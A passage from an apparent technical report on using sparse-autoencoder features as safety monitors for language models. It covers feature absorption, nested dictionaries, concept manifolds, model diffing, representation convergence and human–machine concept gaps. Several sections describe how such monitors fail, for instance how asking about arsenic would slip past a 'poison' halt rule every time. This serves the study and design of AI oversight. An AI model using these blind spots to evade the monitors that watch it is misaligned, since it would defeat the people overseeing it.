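| Other poisons | (1, 0) | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | Halts |
| Arsenic | (1, 1) | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1.41 | Doesn't halt |
| Gardening | (0, 0) | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | Doesn't halt |

If 5 of every 100 poison requests concern arsenic, a rule that misses arsenic still catches the other 95. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, gives a similar example of absorption, in which a "starts with S" feature might fire on 95% of the words that start with S and fail on an arbitrary 5%. The average error is small, but anyone who discovered the gap could get past the rule every time by asking about arsenic. The rule would also get a perfect test score if the operator's labelled cases included no arsenic requests.

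Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries. They think their measure underestimates the problem, since it counts only cases in which the general feature is completely inactive and one other feature clearly takes its place. They tested spelling because the first letter of a word is easy to check. Most kinds of harm have no similar set of known answers, so the rate of absorption in features for them is unknown.

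A name can hide the gap, because someone who has seen feature 6510 fire on dozens of S-words will assume that it fires on "short". Without a name, the operator has less reason to assume this, but also has no list of inputs on which the feature should fire. Chanin and colleagues suggest looking for a difference between a feature's encoder and decoder, which requires no labels. In the example, feature 1 has the decoder direction (1, 0), but to stay silent on arsenic it needs an encoder such as (1, −1), and the cosine similarity of the two is only 0.71. Other things can cause such a difference, so it justifies investigating but doesn't prove absorption.

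A simple repair is to use the dictionary to find a direction and then test the raw activation along it. In the arsenic example, the activation's component along (1, 0) is 1 for arsenic and for other poisons, so a rule that measures this component catches both. The real case looks similar. Feature 1085 points only about a fifth as much in the "starts with S" direction as feature 6510 does, but it fires about five times as strongly, so the two contribute about equally along that direction. Testing the raw activation loses some of the encoder's ability to ignore other concepts that overlap with the direction, so it may cause more false alarms.

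### Comparing dictionaries of different sizes

If larger dictionaries only split old features into finer ones, a small dictionary would be a coarse but complete list. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, as part of studying whether sparse autoencoders find a *canonical* set of features. They call a set canonical if it is unique (there are no variations on it), complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (none of its features divides into smaller ones).

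Leask and colleagues' first method, *stitching*, adds a feature from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measures the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the feature contains information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already had the information and stitching has added it a second time, so an activation of (2, 0) might come out as (4, 0). Trying every combination would take too long, so they used cosine similarity instead. In GPT-2, features whose similarity to every feature in the smaller SAE was below 0.7 tended to reduce the error, and they counted these as new. For Gemma-2 2B the best cut-off was 0.4, which suggests that the usual threshold of 0.7 does not suit every model.

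A dictionary of 1,536 features had 657 (43%) that were new compared with a dictionary of 768, and adding them cut the error by almost 10%. One of them responds to "make sure". The closest features in the smaller dictionary have a similarity to it of only about 0.3, and the smaller SAE reconstructs text much less accurately where the phrase occurs. Between dictionaries of the same size, only 6% of the features lacked a match, so most of the new features come from the change in size rather than from random differences between training runs.

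Leask and colleagues then replaced groups of old features with similar new ones. By adding and swapping features, they moved in steps from 768 features to 12,288, and the error fell on average at each step. But some of the new features resembled several old ones, which is the reverse of splitting. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. Six features, one for each colour and each shape, can describe every coloured shape with two active at a time. Nine features, one for each combination such as "blue square", need only one active at a time. A large enough dictionary will tend to learn the nine, even if the model treats colour and shape separately.

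Researchers looked for features that are combinations of other features by training a *meta-SAE*, an SAE whose training data are the feature directions of another SAE instead of a model's activations. It described the 49,152 features of a GPT-2 dictionary using 2,304 meta-features, about four at a time. It split the feature for Albert Einstein into meta-features for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E, and the feature for the Android operating system into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. In a test, GPT-4o-mini was given only the descriptions of a feature's meta-features and picked the correct feature from five candidates 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing. The meta-features also resembled the features of an ordinary SAE of about the same size.

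Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a canonical set of features, because small dictionaries are incomplete and large ones contain features that are not atomic. They recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. The evidence against atomicity is weaker than the evidence against completeness. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variation in the feature directions, so "Einstein" may contain more than the parts it found. The study also covers just two language models and no very large SAEs. Its results are compatible with Peng and colleagues' finding that most features persist in larger dictionaries, since the rest can split or combine and new ones can appear.

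A safety rule can work without canonical features, as long as the dictionary contains the information the rule needs. But responding to an alarm by deleting a combined feature also removes whatever else that feature represents. After absorption, deleting the arsenic feature from (1, 1) leaves (0, 0), which removes the general idea of poison as well, whereas before absorption it would have left (1, 0).

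### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, try to prevent absorption during training. A Matryoshka SAE contains several nested dictionaries of increasing size. In their main experiment, the SAE reconstructed the activation from the first 2,048 features alone, then from the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. The training loss adds up the errors of all five reconstructions.

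The poison example shows why this helps. Suppose feature 1 belongs to the smallest dictionary and the arsenic feature to a later one. On an arsenic request, the smallest dictionary can use only feature 1. Its squared error is 2 if feature 1 is inactive, because the whole activation (1, 1) is missing, and 1 if feature 1 is active, because only (0, 1) is missing. Training therefore keeps feature 1 active on arsenic requests, so the arsenic feature has to supply only the remaining direction, (0, 1).

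Bussmann and colleagues compared this design with an ordinary BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2 2B, with an average of 40 active features per token.

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate, first-letter test | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variation in activations explained | 72% | 70% |

The Matryoshka SAE was also considerably better at isolating single concepts, so deleting the features for one class of text did less damage to classifiers for other classes. On most measures it improved or held steady as the dictionary grew, while other designs often got worse. It took about 50% longer to train.

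This is a good result with a modest drawback, and an operator who wants a large dictionary should probably start with the nested design. However, it only protects features in the smaller dictionaries from those added later. The loss does not stop two features added at the same stage from absorbing each other. The first 2,048 features will mostly represent concepts that help to reconstruct ordinary text, so the general feature for a rare kind of harm may be added late, along with its own special cases. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) likewise finds the nested design a strong candidate but not a full solution.

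### Concepts on curved surfaces

Nesting suits concepts that form a hierarchy, as poison and arsenic do, but other concepts vary continuously. For *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) took prompts such as "Today it's 70 degrees Fahrenheit outside", changed only the number, and recorded the activations at one layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The activations for temperatures followed a smooth line, while those for days of the week lay on a circle, years on a helix and colours on a curved bowl. Mathematicians call such shapes *manifolds*. When Bhalla and colleagues moved an activation along one of them, such as from Wednesday towards Thursday, the model's answers changed smoothly, which indicates that the model uses the shape.

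An SAE can describe a curve only with straight directions. It can do this by what Bhalla and colleagues call *capture*, where a small fixed group of features spans the flat region containing the whole curve. The same features fire at every point, and their relative strengths give the position. The alternative is *tiling*, where each feature covers a short stretch of the curve. The curve is *shattered* if the stretches barely overlap, and *diluted* if many redundant features overlap and no compact group accounts for the curve.

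Suppose a model represents texts about doses of a drug as points on a quarter-circle, from a tiny dose at (1, 0) to a massive one at (0, 1), and doses beyond the halfway point are dangerous. If a dictionary captures the curve with two features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), a simple rule can halt the model when feature 2 is stronger than feature 1. Another dictionary might divide the curve among four features, each covering a quarter of the range.

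| Position on the curve | Strengths under capture | Active feature under tiling | Dangerous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.98 and 0.17 | A | No |
| 35° | 0.82 and 0.57 | B | No |
| 55° | 0.57 and 0.82 | C | Yes |
| 80° | 0.17 and 0.98 | D | Yes |

If all the operator's labelled overdoses are moderate, a search for the best single feature will return C. A rule built on C catches every moderate overdose and misses every massive one, which is worse than an arbitrary gap because the missed cases are the most harmful. A name would help here, because a person who knew that C meant "moderately excessive dose" would probably see the problem at once. Without a name, the operator needs to know that C and D belong together.

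Bhalla and colleagues propose a way to find this out without labels. They record only whether each feature is on (s = 1) or off (s = −1) for each input and fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

Here hᵢ reflects how often feature i fires, and Jᵢⱼ reflects how features i and j affect each other once the model has accounted for all the others. Features that jointly capture a curve fire at the same time, so their J is positive. If features instead shatter the curve, each covering a different part of it, they exclude one another and their J is strongly negative. A J far from zero in either direction suggests that two features belong to the same group. Cosine similarity between directions doesn't reveal these groups, because features for different parts of a curve can point in unrelated directions.

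In Llama, the method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias. It also found an unexpected group that tracks how uncertain or imprecise a scientific measurement is. An operator could take such a group, mark a few points on it as safe or dangerous, and write the rule in terms of position on the curve. The rule would then also cover doses that nobody labelled, but people would still have to decide where the danger begins.

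In practice the groups are messy. Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE, including Matryoshka SAEs, and all needed far more features than the shapes have dimensions. They place these SAEs in the diluted regime. Some features respond to the last digit of a year, while others respond to the decade. They describe grouping features after training as a workaround and say mixed features make it unreliable. They tested their grouping measures on three concepts, and most of the shapes they studied represent ordered quantities such as age or temperature. Nobody has shown that deception or malicious intent lies on a curve of this kind.

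The geometry may still explain why features are less reproducible than the information they carry, since many different tilings can cover the same curve. When Bhalla and colleagues compared different SAEs of the same model, the feature directions aligned only weakly, but the codes matched closely on inputs from one curve. This favours writing rules for groups of features rather than for single features when an operator plans to replace the dictionary.

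### When the model changes too

In the cases so far, the model and its activations stayed the same, so the operator could always go back to the old dictionary. A new version of the model produces different activations for the same text. The old dictionary still outputs feature values if the new activations have the same length, but feature 5 may no longer track what it used to.

If the operator changes the model and the dictionary together and the rule gets worse, it isn't obvious which change is responsible. Testing all four combinations of old and new model and dictionary on the same labelled cases can separate the two effects. In this invented example, the rule uses feature 5 of the old dictionary or its closest match in the new one, and the numbers are harmful cases caught out of 100.

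| | Old dictionary | New dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 95 | 80 |
| New model | 93 | 78 |

Nearly all of the loss comes from the new dictionary, so the operator should keep the old one for now. If the bottom left number were 60 instead, that would mean the model's own representation had changed, and keeping the old dictionary wouldn't help.

The evidence suggests that most features survive when a model is only trained further. Developers usually train a base model on a lot of text and then *fine-tune* it into a chat assistant. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) compared the base and fine-tuned versions of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. They used a *crosscoder*, an SAE that describes the activations of both models with a single list of strengths but gives each feature a separate direction in each model. If a feature's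 direction has a length of 2 in one model and 0 in the other, only the first model seems to use it, whereas if the lengths are equal, the models share it.

Of a million features, between 4,000 and 5,000 were specific to each model, about 1% in total. Almost all of the shared features pointed in similar directions in the two models. Lindsey and colleagues also cite Kissane and others, who found that SAEs trained on a base model often transfer well to the fine-tuned version. On these figures, a rule written over a randomly chosen feature would very likely survive fine-tuning.

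The features that change during fine-tuning may be the ones that matter for a safety rule, though, because fine-tuning is where developers teach a model how to treat its users. Some of the features that only the base model had concern conversations at odds with how Anthropic trains Claude to behave. A few thousand of the shared features had unrelated or opposed directions in the two models, and Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these concepts in a new way. A rule that kept the base model's direction for such a feature would measure the wrong thing without any obvious sign of failure.

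Counts of changed features may be too low or too high. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) points out that ordinary crosscoders favour shared features, because a feature that helps to reconstruct both models lowers the loss more than one that helps with a single model. This could hide real differences. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) gives reasons to doubt many apparent differences. The sparsity penalty can shrink a feature's direction in the base model to zero even though the concept exists there, or other features in the base model may represent the concept. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, report that features that seem exclusive to one model tend to fire often and on several unrelated things, so they would make poor alarms.

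Another approach updates the dictionary along with the model. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues start with an SAE trained on the original model and fine-tune that SAE to see how its features change. Every feature can then be traced back to an earlier version, so an operator could check whether feature 5 has changed and retest the rule if it has. Crosscoders can trace features in a similar way over a longer period, and *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) uses them to follow features through successive snapshots of one model's training.

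### What different models have in common

If the new model isn't descended from the old one, its activations may have a different number of dimensions, and cosine similarity between old and new directions is then undefined. Researchers can still compare when features fire, as Bricken and colleagues did to match features between two small language models. The base64 feature in one model and its counterpart in the other had activations with a correlation of 0.85 across text, and features for DNA sequences and Hebrew script reached 0.92. But the researchers had picked these features for close study, and the concepts are unusually clear-cut.

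Larger models may also have concepts that smaller ones lack. When Lindsey and colleagues applied a crosscoder to three models of increasing size, the early layers of all three had features in common, as did the late layers. But the middle layers of the two larger models clustered together, apart from those of the smallest. An operator who moves a rule to a larger model therefore can't assume that every relevant feature has a counterpart in the smaller one.

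*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that as neural networks become more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared model of reality, even if one network learns from images and another from text. If so, a rule written for one capable model might carry over to any other.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that part of the evidence for convergence was an artefact. Researchers usually measure similarity by giving two models matching inputs, such as pictures and their captions, and comparing the activations. Some common scores rise by chance when the activations have more dimensions. Researchers also tend to report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs to choose from. More capable models are usually wider and deeper, so they would seem to converge even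 if they didn't.

To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures and repeated the whole comparison, including the choice of the best layers, many times. They set the zero point at the level that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceeded. If that level were 0.30, a raw score of 0.40 would become (0.40 − 0.30)/(1 − 0.30), or about 0.14.

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned pictures. One standard score, CKA, compares the overall pattern of similarities among all inputs. Its correlation with the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. Another score finds the ten inputs most similar to each input in each model and counts how many appear on both lists. Its correlation stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which inputs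 are close to each other, but not on the distances between them or on the overall geometry.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) disputes part of this. It argues that the comparison confused whether the structure is local or global with whether the score depends on exact distances. For a global measure that ignores exact distances, the paper counts the links shared by two models' minimum spanning trees, where each tree is the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. This score survived the correction and generally rose with the models' size, much as the neighbour score did. Both scores fell steeply when the distances also had to agree. At a setting where a 1% difference in distance cut a link's weight to about 37%, only about 6% of either score remained.

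In both papers, relations between inputs carry over better than distances do, and this is the finding that matters most for safety rules. A rule such as "halt if the cosine similarity to this known attack exceeds 0.8" depends on a distance, so its threshold probably won't suit a new model. "Halt if most of the ten nearest labelled examples are attacks" has a better chance of working, because it depends only on which examples are closest. To move this rule, the operator runs the old examples through the new model and recomputes the neighbours, without having to match any features.

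The evidence for this is indirect. Chance agreement on neighbours is only about 1% in these tests, so two models can agree far more than chance and still disagree about most neighbours. The inputs were also captioned pictures, not attacks on a chatbot. But the studies compared vision models with language models, and two language models may well have more in common.

The examples also have to remain valid for the new model. A label such as "this text explains how to make a poison" describes the input and holds for any model, but "the model was misleading the user here" describes what the old model did, and the new one may answer the same question honestly. For rules about a model's own conduct, people therefore have to label the new model's behaviour again.

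## Comparing machine concepts with human ones

Even if all capable models had the same concepts, they could still differ from ours. Chess is a convenient place to look for differences because people have recorded their ideas about it for centuries and ratings measure how well a person or program plays. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess only by playing against itself, so it couldn't have copied ideas from human games.

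*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that the network learned many human chess concepts, which researchers could read from its activations. The match may get worse deeper inside a network. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another model that plays at grandmaster level. They detected human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in deeper ones. They describe this as a drift towards alien representations. However, the deeper layers might still contain the human concepts in a form that the detectors couldn't read. An actual example of a concept that people lack would be better evidence that such concepts exist.

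### Finding a chess concept without a name

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, went looking for examples. AlphaZero picks a move by exploring many possible continuations and estimating how good each one is. For a given position, the researchers took the continuation that AlphaZero rated highest and a worse one that it had also explored. They recorded the network's activations after each move, z⁺ for the better line and z⁻ for the worse one, and searched for a direction v such that

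v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ after every move

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. In this invented example, the activations have three entries and each line has two moves.

| Move | Better line | Worse line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| 2 | (3, 1, 0) | (1, 2, 1) |

The direction (1, 0, 0) meets the condition, giving 2 against 1 at the first move and 3 against 1 at the second. The directions (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) both fail at the second move. Many mixed directions would also pass, so the method favours those with few non-zero entries. It also has to exclude a v of all zeros, which passes trivially. The method adds comparisons with worse lines that branch off at later moves. If AlphaZero rated two lines about equally, the researchers ignored the pair, because the choice between them may have been arbitrary.

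The method uses AlphaZero's own ratings instead of human labels, so nobody has to label a position or suggest an idea to look for. Those ratings are meaningful because the rules of chess define winning. Harm has no such definition, so this part of the method would be hard to copy in a safety rule.

Most directions found this way are familiar ideas or apply to only one position. To find ideas that AlphaZero learned late, Schut and colleagues used positions where two strong versions of the program disagreed about the best move. They then applied two filters.

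The first stage tested whether another network could learn the concept. For each direction v, the researchers collected *prototypes*, which are positions where v separates AlphaZero's best line from a worse one. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the teacher in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. The researchers trained it on some prototypes and tested it on the rest. Students improved much more when trained on prototypes than on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

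The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network and extracted the main directions in each set of activations. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions reconstructed v more accurately than those from the grandmasters' games, for every number of directions they tried. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates would pass both filters.

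The novelty score compares games rather than players' knowledge, so an idea that seldom comes up in human games would count as new even if a grandmaster understood it. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that novelty is partly subjective, since a new concept may combine several old ones.

### Four grandmasters

The researchers then tried to teach the concepts to four grandmasters, all of whom had held world championship titles. Each solved puzzles for three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and then solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers didn't name or describe any of the concepts to them. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

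| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four improved, but this would happen by luck one time in 16 if each had been equally likely to get better or worse. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, fell on two and stayed the same on three. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least eight of the ten changes would be rises about 5% of the time. The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but the counts imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain is probably real, but less certain than the published standard error suggests.

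The grandmasters may have learned the specific concepts, or they may have learned only that AlphaZero's answers tend to be strange, and so looked harder for strange moves. Schut and colleagues mention the second possibility but think that such experienced players are less prone to it. A control group of grandmasters who studied random AlphaZero positions could have tested this, but the researchers made that comparison only for the student networks. Each grandmaster also saw a different set of concepts, so the result for any one concept comes from a single player.

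Results from four people can show that this kind of learning is plausible for some of the world's best players, but not what share of machine concepts people can learn or whether less expert people could learn any.

One concept is especially relevant to unnamed features because the grandmaster who studied it may have learned to use it even though nobody could define it. The grandmaster solved none of four puzzles before studying the concept and two of four afterward. In one puzzle, White provokes a small weakness near Black's king and can later sacrifice the queen because of it. In another, White prepares to advance a pawn in front of its own king, an idea the grandmaster called "not natural". The researchers say it isn't clear exactly what the two puzzles have in common.

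A safety reviewer might learn to recognise an unnamed feature in the same way, by studying cases where it is active. But the grandmasters' scores measured agreement with AlphaZero, and that agreement is useful because AlphaZero plays better than they do. A reviewer who can predict when feature 5 will be active knows what the model responds to, but still has to decide whether it is harmful.

### New words for machine concepts

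*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) cites the chess study as evidence that machine concepts can be alien but learnable. It argues that people should invent words for such concepts instead of reusing existing words. For example, researchers found a neuron that tracked whether a text was positive or negative and called it the "sentiment neuron". A new word would have reminded them that the neuron's concept might differ from human ideas of sentiment in ways they hadn't found yet.

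One objection is that a long enough description in existing words can cover any concept. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be possible but consider it impractical. People who had to describe a house every time they mentioned one would find it hard to talk about houseboats. This is a good reason to want short names, but brevity matters less in a safety rule, where an accurate page of description would be more useful than a short word that nobody understands.

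Their method teaches the new word to a language model. A model represents each word or piece of a word as a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers add one new embedding and leave the rest of the model unchanged, so the model works exactly as before when the new word isn't used. They then write prompts that contain the word, each with a preferred answer and a rejected one. Training adjusts only the new embedding to make the preferred answers more likely.

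They trained three words for Google's Gemma:

- **A length word** replaced "ensure" in requests such as "ensure that the response is between 400 and 600 words". The ordinary model never met the length limits on the test questions. With the new word it met them much more often.
- **A diversity word** asked for an answer unlike the previous ones. When the ordinary model had to guess a secret number from 1 to 9, it nearly always said 5 or 7, and had only about a 20% chance of being right at least once in 100 guesses. The new word made its guesses much more varied.
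- **A word for "good" by Gemma's own standards** came from answers that Gemma had scored itself. Answers to prompts asking for "extremely good" responses later got an average score of 3.8 out of 5 from Gemma, against 3.2 for "extremely not good" ones.

People knew what they wanted from the first two words. For the third, they chose the procedure but never said which answers were good. The word refers to whatever distinguishes Gemma's high-scoring answers from its low-scoring ones, and people have to use the word to find out what that is, so it doesn't name a category they already had. In principle, an operator could make a word for feature 5 in the same way, using pairs of texts in which the feature is strong in one and absent in the other. That would make feature 5 easier to refer to but wouldn't explain it.

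### Asking the model what the word means

A model may be able to explain a word learned this way. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained words for seven simple concepts on a newer version of Gemma. They asked the model for synonyms and descriptions of the words, although its training had included neither. They checked a description by putting it into the prompt in place of the word and measuring whether the model behaved the same way, a method they call *plug-in evaluation*.

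The table gives results for four of the concepts. A score of 0% means the model behaved as usual, and 100% means it showed the concept as strongly as the training examples did.

| Concept | Learned word | Model's description | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% |
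| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 25% |

The descriptions worked well on average, but a description can pass this test without being accurate. The researchers had trained the "wrong answers" word on incorrect answers. The description, which a second model compiled from Gemma's replies, called for unhelpful responses, random strings of characters and misspellings. It scored even higher than the word, presumably because gibberish also counts as a wrong answer. Anyone who relied on the description would expect nonsense and might not recognise a fluent, confident falsehood as the same concept.

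Explanations that make no sense to people can also work. An early version of the word for single-sentence answers had "lack" among its synonyms. When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median length of answers from Gemini, another Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a *machine-only synonym* for brevity, and a human reviewer would probably have rejected it.

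The researchers also trained a word for answers that a stronger model assigns a higher probability. People can define this concept but probably can't recognise it by reading an answer. The learned word produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% for five examples in the prompt. For short answers, the examples did better, with 92% against 74% for the learned word. This suggests that learned words are most useful where people can't easily recognise the concept.

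These experiments concern control more than detection. Using a new word in a prompt changes what a model writes, but a safety rule has to detect harmful behaviour that nobody asked for.

### Known and unknown concepts

SAEs extract candidate concepts from a model without anyone first specifying what to look for. This is why Peng and colleagues recommend them for finding unknown concepts rather than for acting on known ones.

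SAEs have also performed poorly on known concepts outside the 113 classification tasks mentioned earlier. In a test with 500 known concepts, four other methods, including simply asking a language model, detected the concepts better than an SAE did. Prompting and fine-tuning were also better than SAEs at making a model write about a chosen concept. Peng and colleagues attribute the poor detection to information lost in an SAE's reconstruction.

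The evidence that SAEs are useful comes from open questions, where researchers don't know in advance which concepts matter. One group trained an SAE on news headlines, selected the features that best predicted how much attention a headline got, and had a language model describe them. The resulting hypotheses held up statistically more often than those from other methods, and human raters found them more helpful. In another study, after a language model wrote a line of verse ending in "grab it", a feature for "rabbit" was active before the model began the next line, which ended in that word. Researchers have also applied SAEs to the human ratings used to train chat models and found that raters often preferred toxic answers, a pattern few people would have thought to test for.

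The division between known and unknown concepts isn't strict. Peng and colleagues mention newer methods that make SAEs more competitive on known concepts. They also accept that someone could consider those tasks more important.

Their explanation for the difference implies that a rule over an unnamed feature uses an SAE both to find an unknown concept and to detect it, and SAEs are worse at detection. An unreliable feature can still lead to a good hypothesis, because once people have put the concept into words, they can mark the headlines by hand and check whether the concept predicts attention, without using the feature again. But a rule that halts a model when feature 5 fires keeps depending on the feature, so every error in the feature becomes an error in the rule.

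An operator could avoid this without naming the feature. They would use it only to find suspicious cases, people would label which of those are harmful, and a classifier trained on the raw activations would do the daily monitoring. Because this method relies on people's labels, it works only for harms that people can recognise.

### Counting features that match no label

Researchers can use protein models to count how many features match existing human knowledge. These models treat a protein as a text made of amino acids. Biologists have already described the parts and functions of many proteins in a database called Swiss-Prot, so researchers can compare each feature's activity with these descriptions.

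Most features have no matching human concept. *RumiFold* (2026) describes dictionaries of 16,384 features, tested against more than 9,000 biological concepts. In the main dictionary, 13.7% of the active features matched a concept, compared with 1.1% for an untrained dictionary. In *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a dictionary of 20,480 features produced 2,677 good matches with concepts, so at most 13% of the features had one. Those matches covered 233 of the 476 concepts tested, leaving about half without a good match.

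Some of the 87% of features that had no match in Swiss-Prot may still correspond to human concepts. Swiss-Prot is incomplete, and *RumiFold* notes that a missing annotation counts against a feature even if the feature is right. Matching features to single concepts also misses those that correspond to a combination of several. *InterPLM* (2024) describes a group of features that matched nothing in Swiss-Prot, but that researchers identified by hand as responding to a known family of enzymes, the glycosyltransferases.

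In *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026), GPT-5 agents wrote biological descriptions for all 16,384 features in a dictionary for one protein model. *RumiFold* compared a dictionary for a model of the same family with Swiss-Prot and matched only 21.3% of the features. The dictionaries differ, but most of the gap probably comes from the procedures, because a language model can write something about any feature, while a fixed list like Swiss-Prot covers only concepts that biologists have already recorded.

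Matching features to a fixed list of concepts is less likely to produce false matches than writing free-form labels for them. In the *InterPLM* study, dictionaries for networks with random weights had no features that matched its Swiss-Prot concepts, though hundreds matched single amino acids. Free-form labels can score well even on an untrained language model. A match with labels that existed beforehand is therefore better evidence that a feature has a real human counterpart, but no list comparable to Swiss-Prot exists for harmful behaviour.

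### Naming features after the fact

Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, built image classifiers by finding features first and naming them later. They trained an SAE on the image activations of CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same space. From a list of 20,000 common English words, they named each feature after the word whose embedding was closest to the feature's direction. They then trained a simple classifier on the feature strengths.

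The classifier reached 72.9% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, compared with 73.3% for one trained on CLIP's raw activations. The calculation doesn't use the names, so deleting them all wouldn't change the accuracy.

In a user study, Rao and colleagues asked people whether the pictures that activated a feature had something in common and, if so, whether the feature's name described it. Some features matched no consistent human concept, while others were consistent but had the wrong name. Both problems were more common when the feature's direction was far from that of its name. The study doesn't give a general failure rate, because the researchers chose features with good, middling and poor matches.

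Some errors came from the vocabulary. Two features got the name "bridge", although one responded to arch bridges and the other to suspension bridges. When the researchers added "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" to the list, each feature got the right name. When they removed "bridge" instead, the names became "Prague" and "Lisbon", two cities with well-known bridges. The procedure always returns the closest word, even if no word fits.

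The same study also contains a strong argument for names. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish land birds from water birds, using pictures in which every land bird was on land and every water bird on water. The labels therefore did not favor features of the birds over features of the background. People then read the names of the features and kept only the features whose names concerned birds. Accuracy rose from 57.5% to 71.3% on water birds pictured on land, and from 71.3% to 86.6% on land birds pictured on water.

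The training labels alone could not have supported this choice, because both kinds of feature fitted them. Without names for the features, the operator would have had to realise that the background might be a problem and get new pictures of birds in the wrong place. Safety data may contain similar coincidences, for example if all the harmful requests in a collection come from one website and share its style.

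### What examples can verify

A person can check whether the inputs that activate an unnamed feature have something in common. Suppose someone reads 40 of these inputs, chosen at random, and all 40 are about poison. They can be 95% confident that no more than about 7% of the inputs that activate the feature are about anything else. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 inputs. If the 40 inputs are instead the ones that activate the feature most strongly, the limit doesn't apply to those that activate it more weakly.

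People need a different sample to find what the feature misses, such as the arsenic requests in the earlier example. Even a tentative label helps them choose that sample, because it gives them a testable prediction of where the feature should fire. Auditors can likewise use labels to decide what to test next.

Like the grandmasters, a reviewer can also study some examples and then predict the feature's activity on new ones. This needs no label and gives a clear score. But a reviewer who studied the first thousand recordings of the diamond vault could predict both P and Q perfectly and still not know which of them a hidden theft would activate.

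A plausible label is most likely to mislead people when they test it only on cases that other explanations would also fit. Photographs of Lisbon's famous bridge would seem to confirm that a feature means "Lisbon", even if the feature actually responded to that type of bridge. Testing it on a Lisbon street with no bridge, or on a similar bridge in another city, would reveal the mistake. An operator can test an unnamed feature in the same way, by changing one aspect of an input and checking whether the feature responds. But someone has to decide which aspect to change, and they can only choose from differences they have thought of.

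## Rules written as regions of activation space

A proof can cover every input in a region, including inputs that nobody thought to test. In small networks, researchers have proved rules about which neurons are on and off. Language models are too large for such proofs, so researchers have drawn boundaries around safe activations and measured how often the boundaries fail.

### Proofs about single inputs

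Researchers formally verify a neural network by choosing a region of inputs and proving that the output has some property for every input in that region. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes the most widely studied case, which starts from one input with a known correct answer. Researchers then prove that no small change to this input alters the network's answer. For a picture, "small" usually means that no pixel changes by more than a fixed amount, such as 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

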